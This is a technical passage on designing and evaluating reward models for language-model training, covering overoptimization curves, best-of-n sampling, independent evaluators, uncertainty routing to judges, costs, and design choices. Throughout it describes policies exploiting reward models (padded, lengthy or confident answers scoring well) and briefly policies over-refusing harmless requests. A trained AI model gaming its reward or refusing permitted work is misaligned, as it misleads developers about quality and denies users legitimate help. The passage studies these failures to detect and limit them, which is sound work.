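Automatic rewriting can introduce unintended changes, such as fixing typos while adding length. RATE, a method that Lu and colleagues cite, accounts for this by rewriting each response twice. For example, it shortens a long response and then lengthens it again. The developer compares the two rewritten versions because both include changes typical of the rewriting model. People should also check a sample of the edits to confirm that quality hasn't changed.

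### Best-of-n and the overoptimization curve

Best-of-n sampling shows how a reward model behaves under increasing optimization pressure without any policy training. The developer draws a large pool of responses, has the reward model pick the best of 4, 16, 64 and so on, and scores the winners with a separate evaluator. A pairwise judge can pick each winner through a tournament.

Gao and colleagues found that the results follow simple curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and R the gain in gold reward. For best-of-n and reinforcement learning respectively, they fitted:

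R = d · (α − β · d)

R = d · (α − β · log d)

The coefficient α describes how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and β describes how strongly overoptimization pulls it down. The curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, this means α − 2βd = 0, so the peak is at d = α / (2β) and its height is α² / (4β). For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) and its height is β · d.

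If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at a gain of 1.0 when d = 2, which is a KL of 4 nats or about 148 samples. The gain falls back to zero at d = 4. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at a gain of 1.36 when d = 2.72, which is a KL of 7.4 nats.

A developer can estimate the peak before reaching it. Dividing the best-of-n formula by d gives R/d = α − β · d, a straight line in d. Suppose the gain is 0.75 at d = 1 (about 6 samples) and 0.94 at d = 1.5 (about 25 samples). The ratios are 0.75 and 0.625, so the line has a slope of −0.25 and an intercept of 1, which again puts the predicted peak at d = 2. Real measurements are noisy, so the fit needs more than two points. For reinforcement learning, the same plot works with log d on the horizontal axis, though the formula fails very close to d = 0. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using up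 to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the KL at the best-of-n peak is not a safe budget for PPO. In these experiments, the relation between proxy and gold scores was more similar across the two methods, so the proxy score at the best-of-n peak is a better rough guide. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL, though the larger one gained less.

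More preference data raises the safe limit on KL only slowly. Under the bound that Aouad and colleagues derived, collecting ten times as many labels increases the limit by about 2.3 nats. They also measured slow growth in best-of-n sampling, and it held when random noise changed about a third of the labels.

### A policy run with an independent evaluator

The short policy run should use the real training algorithm and save checkpoints regularly. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, show why testing only the final checkpoint is not enough. They trained pairwise judges for creative writing, then used them to label new pairs of stories written by a policy for DPO. A 32-billion-parameter gold judge compared the resulting policies and gave them Elo ratings, on which a 400-point lead normally means ten wins for every loss.

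When a policy was trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before its verdict, the policy's rating peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, the gold judge would prefer the peak policy to the final one in about 85% of comparisons. Another policy, trained with the same judge model before that model had any preference training, ended at 542, so the untrained judge looked better at the final checkpoint.

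Accuracy was again a poor predictor of policy quality. At every size, reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge on stored stories more often than verdict-only judges did, but the verdict-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. Some earlier checkpoints of a reasoning judge also trained better policies than later, more accurate ones. The two kinds of judge were trained differently, so the cause is uncertain. The gold judge also gave verdicts without reasoning and came from the same Qwen3 family, so it may share more errors with the verdict-only judges. A limited follow-up with a different evaluator was inconclusive.

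An evaluator that shares errors with the reward model will show improvements that don't exist. If the two models' errors are normally distributed with equal variance and a correlation of 0.6, and the policy finds responses that the reward model overrates by 1 point, the evaluator will overrate them by 0.6 points on average. Training on the same preference data is one source of shared errors, as with the T5 evaluator in the ensemble experiments.

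Malik and colleagues had reward models score responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models built on Llama, Qwen or Tulu ranked responses from their own family higher than other reward models did, even among reward models trained on the same preference data. A reward model may work best with a policy from its own family, but the evaluator should come from a different family and be trained on different labels.

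People should still judge a sample, because two unrelated models can both favour long or confident answers. With 400 blind comparisons between the trained and starting policies, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is 2.5 points, which is small enough to detect a clear improvement but not a small one. If the evaluator reports a large gain and people see none, the developer should distrust both the evaluator and the reward model.

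### When to stop and when to collect new labels

Training should stop when the evaluator's score has not risen for several checkpoints, even if the reward is still climbing. The developer then returns to the highest-scoring checkpoint and tests it on fresh prompts, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually a little too high. A sharp rise in length, lists or refusals is a reason to pause sooner and have people read the responses.

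New labels are worth collecting when the evaluator or human raters show that quality has stalled well below what the product needs, or when the reward model becomes less accurate on the current policy's responses. People can check this accuracy by labeling a few hundred new pairs at intervals. Accuracy may also fall because the responses have become more alike, so the developer should measure how often two labelers agree on the same pairs. If their agreement has fallen just as much, the reward model may be no worse than before.

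Adding more labels of the old kind helps little. In Aouad and colleagues' theory, going from 100,000 to 200,000 comparisons raises the limit on the achievable gain by only about 3%. Labels on the current policy's responses should help more. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, replacing stored pairs with pairs of the policy's own responses raised accuracy on that policy's responses by 7 points and doubled the reward variance, though a model supplied those labels.

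Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model on fresh labels during a run. If the run has k equal stages with new labels for each, the predicted gain in gold reward becomes

R = d · (α − β · log d + β · log k)

With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 4, one stage gives a gain of 1.23 and two stages give 2.61. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same after each retraining and that the distances simply add up, which the paper did not test. The formula also cannot hold as stages become arbitrarily short. Even under these assumptions, fresh labels reduce only the part of the loss described by β. Random errors in the reward model lower α and waste some of the optimisation at every stage.

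## Counting the costs and choosing a design

With eight responses to one prompt, the number of passes through a reward model ranges from 8 to 56. The table also counts how much text each design reads, assuming a prompt of 500 tokens and responses of 400 tokens each:

| Design | Passes | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar head | 8 | 7,200 |
| Several objective heads on one backbone | 8 | 7,200 |
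| Five ensemble heads on one backbone | 8 | 7,200 |
| Five full reward models | 40 | 36,000 |
| Pairwise judge, one baseline | 8 | 10,400 |
| Pairwise judge, seeded knockout | 15 | 19,500 |
| Pairwise judge, all pairs | 28 | 36,400 |
| Pairwise judge, all pairs in both orders | 56 | 72,800 |

A judge that compares all pairs makes fewer passes than five full models but processes slightly more text, because each input contains two responses. With caching, the judge handles about seven times as many tokens as a scalar head, instead of about ten. If the server computes the prompt only once, a scalar head processes 3,700 tokens. A judge that also reuses its work on each first response processes 26,100 for all pairs in both orders.

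### Costs that pass counts leave out

A judge that reasons before giving its verdict takes longer, because a model can read its input in parallel but generates one token at a time. *CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one 32-billion-parameter judge generates about 900 tokens per comparison on RewardBench and 1,100 on RM-Bench. The 8-billion-parameter judge that Wu and colleagues trained takes 0.12 seconds to give a single-letter verdict and 27 seconds when it reasons first.

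In a training run the gap is smaller, because a server handles many comparisons at once. Song and colleagues timed three reward models with the same 32B backbone. They used 8 GPUs to train each reward model and 16 for each policy run, half of them to serve the reward model. The last two columns convert their times into GPU-hours:

| Reward model | Reward model training (hours) | Policy run (hours) | Scoring per step (seconds) | GPU-hours with one policy run | GPU-hours with three policy runs |
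|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar head | 21 | 38 | 133 | 776 | 1,992 |
| Pairwise judge (RM-R1) | 60 | 108 | 560 | 2,208 | 5,664 |
| Critique and score for one response (IRPM) | 82 | 47 | 210 | 1,408 | 2,912 |

The pairwise judge costs 2.8 times as much as the scalar head, regardless of the number of policy runs. IRPM costs 81% more than the scalar head with one policy run but only 46% more with three, because most of its extra cost is in training the reward model. Developers rarely get a policy right on the first run, so the last column is often more realistic.

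Latency depends on which comparisons can run at the same time. With enough hardware, all 28 comparisons among eight responses take about as long as one. A seeded knockout needs only 15 comparisons, but its seeding stage and three rounds must run in sequence, which takes 108 seconds at 27 seconds per verdict.

At 16 bits per parameter, a 32B judge needs 64 gigabytes of memory before it generates any text, not far below the 80 that five separate 8B models need. Separate models also take more training. In the experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, three separate reward models took nine passes through the data in total, while the three-headed model took one.

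Ensembles and judges can learn from the same comparisons as a scalar head, but objective heads need labels for each objective. The Skywork team paid $0.10 to $0.70 per label. At those rates, 50,000 comparisons would cost $5,000 to $35,000, and separate judgments on three objectives would cost up to three times as much. The increase may be smaller if one annotator reads each pair once and judges it on all three objectives.

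### Sending uncertain cases to a slower judge

A developer can let a fast model decide the easy comparisons and send the uncertain ones to a judge that reasons. The overall gain in accuracy is the share of pairs sent to the judge multiplied by the judge's accuracy advantage on those pairs. Suppose the fast model is right on 55% of the most uncertain tenth of pairs and the judge is right on 75%. Sending that tenth to the judge then adds 2 percentage points to overall accuracy.

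Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained an 8B pairwise classifier on about 6,800 human-labelled pairs and used DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, as the judge. The classifier computes its uncertainty about a pair as

u = √(1 + λ · φᵀ Σ φ)

Here φ is a set of features computed from the final hidden state, λ is a scaling factor, and Σ is a matrix that makes the result small in directions the training pairs covered well. The uncertainty u is close to 1 for familiar pairs and larger for unfamiliar ones. The classifier divides its log-odds by u, so log-odds of 2 give a probability of 88% when u is 1 and 81% when u is 1.4.

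This measure separates unfamiliar pairs from pairs on which people would disagree. A judge that generalises better is more likely to help with the unfamiliar pairs.

Xu and colleagues compared their router with one that sent the same number of pairs to the judge at random:

| Benchmark | Pairs sent to the judge (%) | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent (%) | Accuracy, random pairs sent (%) | Time with uncertain pairs sent (seconds) |
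|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0 | 87.3 | 87.3 | 107 |
| RewardBench | 9.2 | 89.2 | 87.5 | 245 |
| RewardBench | 42.5 | 91.6 | 89.1 | 609 |
| RewardBench | 100 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 1,113 |
| RM-Bench | 0 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 518 |
| RM-Bench | 10.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 | 1,113 |
| RM-Bench | 44.1 | 81.9 | 77.1 | 3,007 |
| RM-Bench | 100 | 88.1 | 88.1 | 5,642 |

The judge also takes longer on uncertain pairs, so equal numbers of calls don't take equal time. On RewardBench the router is still clearly faster, reaching 89.2% in 245 seconds while random routing takes 541 seconds to reach 89.1%. On RM-Bench the advantage is smaller. The router reaches 76.6% in 2,200 seconds, and random routing reaches 77.1% in 2,615 seconds.

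For policy training, Xu and colleagues sampled four responses per prompt and set each response's advantage to its average log-odds against the other three. On uncertain pairs, the judge's verdict replaced the classifier's. Suppose the classifier gives a response log-odds of 0.8, 0.3 and 1.1, for an advantage of 0.73. If the third comparison goes to the judge, which prefers the other response, and the judge's confidence is set at 95%, the router replaces 1.1 with −2.94 and the advantage becomes −0.61. A single verdict can therefore reverse an update, and this happens more easily when the developer assigns the judge a higher confidence.

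The policy gains were modest. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, the starting policy won 24.5% of comparisons. Training with the classifier alone raised this to 28.1%, routing 18.3% of pairs to the judge raised it to 29.8%, and sending a similar share chosen at random raised it to 28.5%. Differences this small could be partly noise. No policy was trained with the judge deciding every pair, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the possible benefit the router captured. Routing did greatly reduce judging time. The judge's service handled 200 requests a minute, so judging all of the roughly 117,000 comparisons would have taken almost ten hours, while the routed share needed less than two.

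### One model that decides when to reason

The fast and slow judges can also be the same model. Wu and colleagues' Fast-Slow Thinking RM first gives its verdict as a letter. It then reasons only if the probabilities of the two letters are close and too much probability has gone to other tokens. Each threshold is the average of that quantity over the training pairs that the fast verdict got right.

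On the three benchmarks reported earlier, the 8B hybrid averages 84.3%, almost the same as when it always reasons. It gives only the verdict letter, without reasoning, on 39% of pairs, and about 96% of those verdicts are correct. The hybrid takes 44% less time than always reasoning on RewardBench but only 9.5% less on JudgeBench, where more pairs are hard.

On JudgeBench, reasoning corrected a wrong fast verdict on 25.7% of pairs but made a right one wrong on 18.1%. A perfect router would reach 90.3% accuracy there, compared with 73.0% for the hybrid, so better routing could improve accuracy as well as speed.

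Zhu and colleagues use a similar gate in CAMEL, a 14B model that skips reasoning only when the log-odds of its first verdict are at least 5 in either direction, or a confidence of at least 99.3%. During training, they gave the model each pair twice, once with A and once with B as its supposed first verdict, and rewarded only the final verdict. This keeps the model from learning to repeat its first verdict. On the same three benchmarks, CAMEL averages 76.8% with the first verdict alone, 81.1% with the gate and 82.9% when it always reasons.

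A good scalar head weakens the case for both hybrids. Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar head on an 8B backbone, was trained on a far larger dataset and generates no text. It scores slightly higher than CAMEL's best result and about one point below Wu and colleagues' hybrid. Zhu and colleagues call CAMEL state of the art, but the only Skywork models in their comparison are older ones.

In all three systems the fast model takes both responses as input, so none uses an ordinary scalar head. Xu and colleagues avoided a scalar head because each prompt's scores have an arbitrary offset, which makes the uncertainty of a single score hard to define. The offset cancels when two scores for the same prompt are subtracted, so a developer could measure the uncertainty of the difference instead. With the Bayesian linear head described in the section on ensembles, the developer would put the difference between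 the two responses' hidden states into the formula in place of a single hidden state.

Hahami and colleagues point out that such a head adds only one matrix-vector product to the backbone pass. With a hidden state of 4,096 entries, that product takes about 17 million multiplications, compared with roughly 8 billion per token in an 8B backbone. Eight passes would therefore supply all 28 score gaps and their uncertainties. Sending a tenth of the pairs to a judge would add about three comparisons per prompt. These estimates are promising, but a developer would still have to test whether the combination trains better policies.

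Every router misses some errors that the fast model makes with confidence. A measure based on distance from the training data may catch strange text that an ensemble scores highly, but it can miss a padded answer that resembles the training data. With a fixed uncertainty threshold, the cost of running the judge can also grow during training, because more pairs exceed the threshold as the policy moves towards unfamiliar text. Sending a fixed share of the most uncertain pairs keeps that cost constant, but leaves more of the doubtful pairs to the fast model as training goes on.

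### The designs side by side

The compute column again assumes eight responses to one prompt:

| Design | Signal | Compute | Labels | Errors reduced | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar head | One score per response, comparable within a prompt | 8 short passes | Comparisons | Few by itself; depends on the data | Length and style shortcuts, unfamiliar text, cyclic preferences |
| Pairwise judge | A verdict or probability for two responses | 8 to 56 longer passes, plus any reasoning | Comparisons | Missed differences between similar answers; some style errors if it reasons | Position bias, persuasive formatting, dependence on the opponents |
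| Objective heads | One score per objective, plus a combining rule | 8 passes on one backbone, or 8 per separate model | Labels for every objective | Contradictions between objectives, hidden trade-offs | Heads that measure nearly the same thing, errors in the weakest head |
| Ensemble | One combined score and a measure of disagreement | 8 passes on one backbone, or 40 with five models | Comparisons | Errors that differ between members | Errors that every member shares |
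| Fast model with a judge | A score gap or a verdict | Fast passes, plus judge calls for uncertain pairs | Comparisons | Uncertain errors that the judge can correct | Confident errors, the judge's own biases |

### A small team with 50,000 comparisons

Suppose a small team is training an 8B Llama policy as a general assistant and has 50,000 human comparisons. The best starting point is probably one scalar head, with GRPO as the training algorithm. Scoring eight responses then takes eight forward passes, and the scores' arbitrary offsets don't affect training.

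The team should train two candidates. One continues training from an open reward model in the policy's own family, such as the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2. The other starts from the team's own supervised model, since Malik and colleagues found that PPO benefited more from a reward model with the same lineage as the policy than from one with a high benchmark score. Holding out 2,000 comparisons gives a standard error of about one percentage point at 72% accuracy.

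It is also worth adding the public HelpSteer2 ratings during training and using only the preference head afterwards. In the joint-training experiments described earlier, this raised benchmark accuracy when the training set had 40,000 comparisons, about as many as this team has. It requires no new labels and no extra passes during policy training.

The best argument against a scalar head is that a pairwise judge scored six points higher when Song and colleagues trained both on the same data. Starting from an open reward model should close some of that gap, because the scalar head no longer has to learn everything from the team's own data. Higher judge accuracy also doesn't guarantee a better policy, as the creative-writing experiments in the previous section showed.

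The money spent on the judge's extra compute could be more useful if it went to labeling the current policy's responses, which would address the reward model's most likely weakness. In Song and colleagues' timings, the judge takes 1,432 extra GPU-hours for one policy run. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $2,900, enough for 4,000 to 29,000 new labels at Skywork's rates.

The team should add a judge for uncertain pairs if it is much more accurate on them, as measured against people's choices between the policy's own responses. If a tenth of the pairs are uncertain, a gain of 20 points on them would raise overall accuracy by 2 points, which would probably justify the expense, but a gain of 5 points would add only half a point. If most users ask for mathematics or code, the team should test a reasoning judge from the start, because reasoning helps most on hard, checkable questions.

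An ensemble is worth using if reward models with different seeds choose different winners in best-of-16 and people usually prefer the responses that a cautious combination of the models selects. If every seed picks the same padded answers, the team needs new labels instead.

### A team with a firm safety requirement

Suppose another team has comparisons for helpfulness and a different set of responses that annotators marked safe or unsafe. It should train a separate model on each dataset, so scoring eight responses takes 16 passes. Two heads on one backbone would halve this, but the objectives could interfere in training. Separate models also let the team retrain the harm model after finding a new kind of attack without changing the helpfulness scores.

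The combined reward should use a floor on the harm score, so that every response that fails gets less reward than every response that passes. The team should still rank the failing responses by harm score, because if all eight responses in a group fail and get the same reward, GRPO learns nothing from that group.

Safe and unsafe labels give the harm score a fixed zero point, so the team can send individual responses to a judge. In the earlier example with a floor of 0.5, a response with a true score of 0.45 wrongly passed 31% of the time. If a slower judge reviews every response that scores between 0.4 and 0.6, the 0.45 response passes without review only 7% of the time, though the judge will also make some mistakes. If 15% of responses fall in that band, the review adds 1.2 judge calls per prompt.

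Even with this review, the reward can't guarantee that the policy is safe, because training favours responses that pass by mistake. The team therefore needs people to check the policy's outputs before release. For example, to be 95% confident that fewer than one response in 1,000 is harmful, they would have to check about 3,000 randomly sampled responses and find none harmful. That result would apply only to prompts like those in the sample, so deliberate attacks need a separate test.

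Some results would justify a different design. If two heads on one backbone match the separate models on both kinds of label and on the policy's own responses, the team can use them and save eight passes. If the policy starts refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, the harm model needs more examples of safe answers to them, and raising the floor would make the problem worse. If annotators often disagree about what is harmful, the team should write narrower rules and relabel the disputed cases before trying a larger model or an ensemble. If testers keep finding harmful responses that score well above the floor, those responses should go into the harm model's next training set. Widening the review band won't help much, because the harm model scores them as clearly safe.
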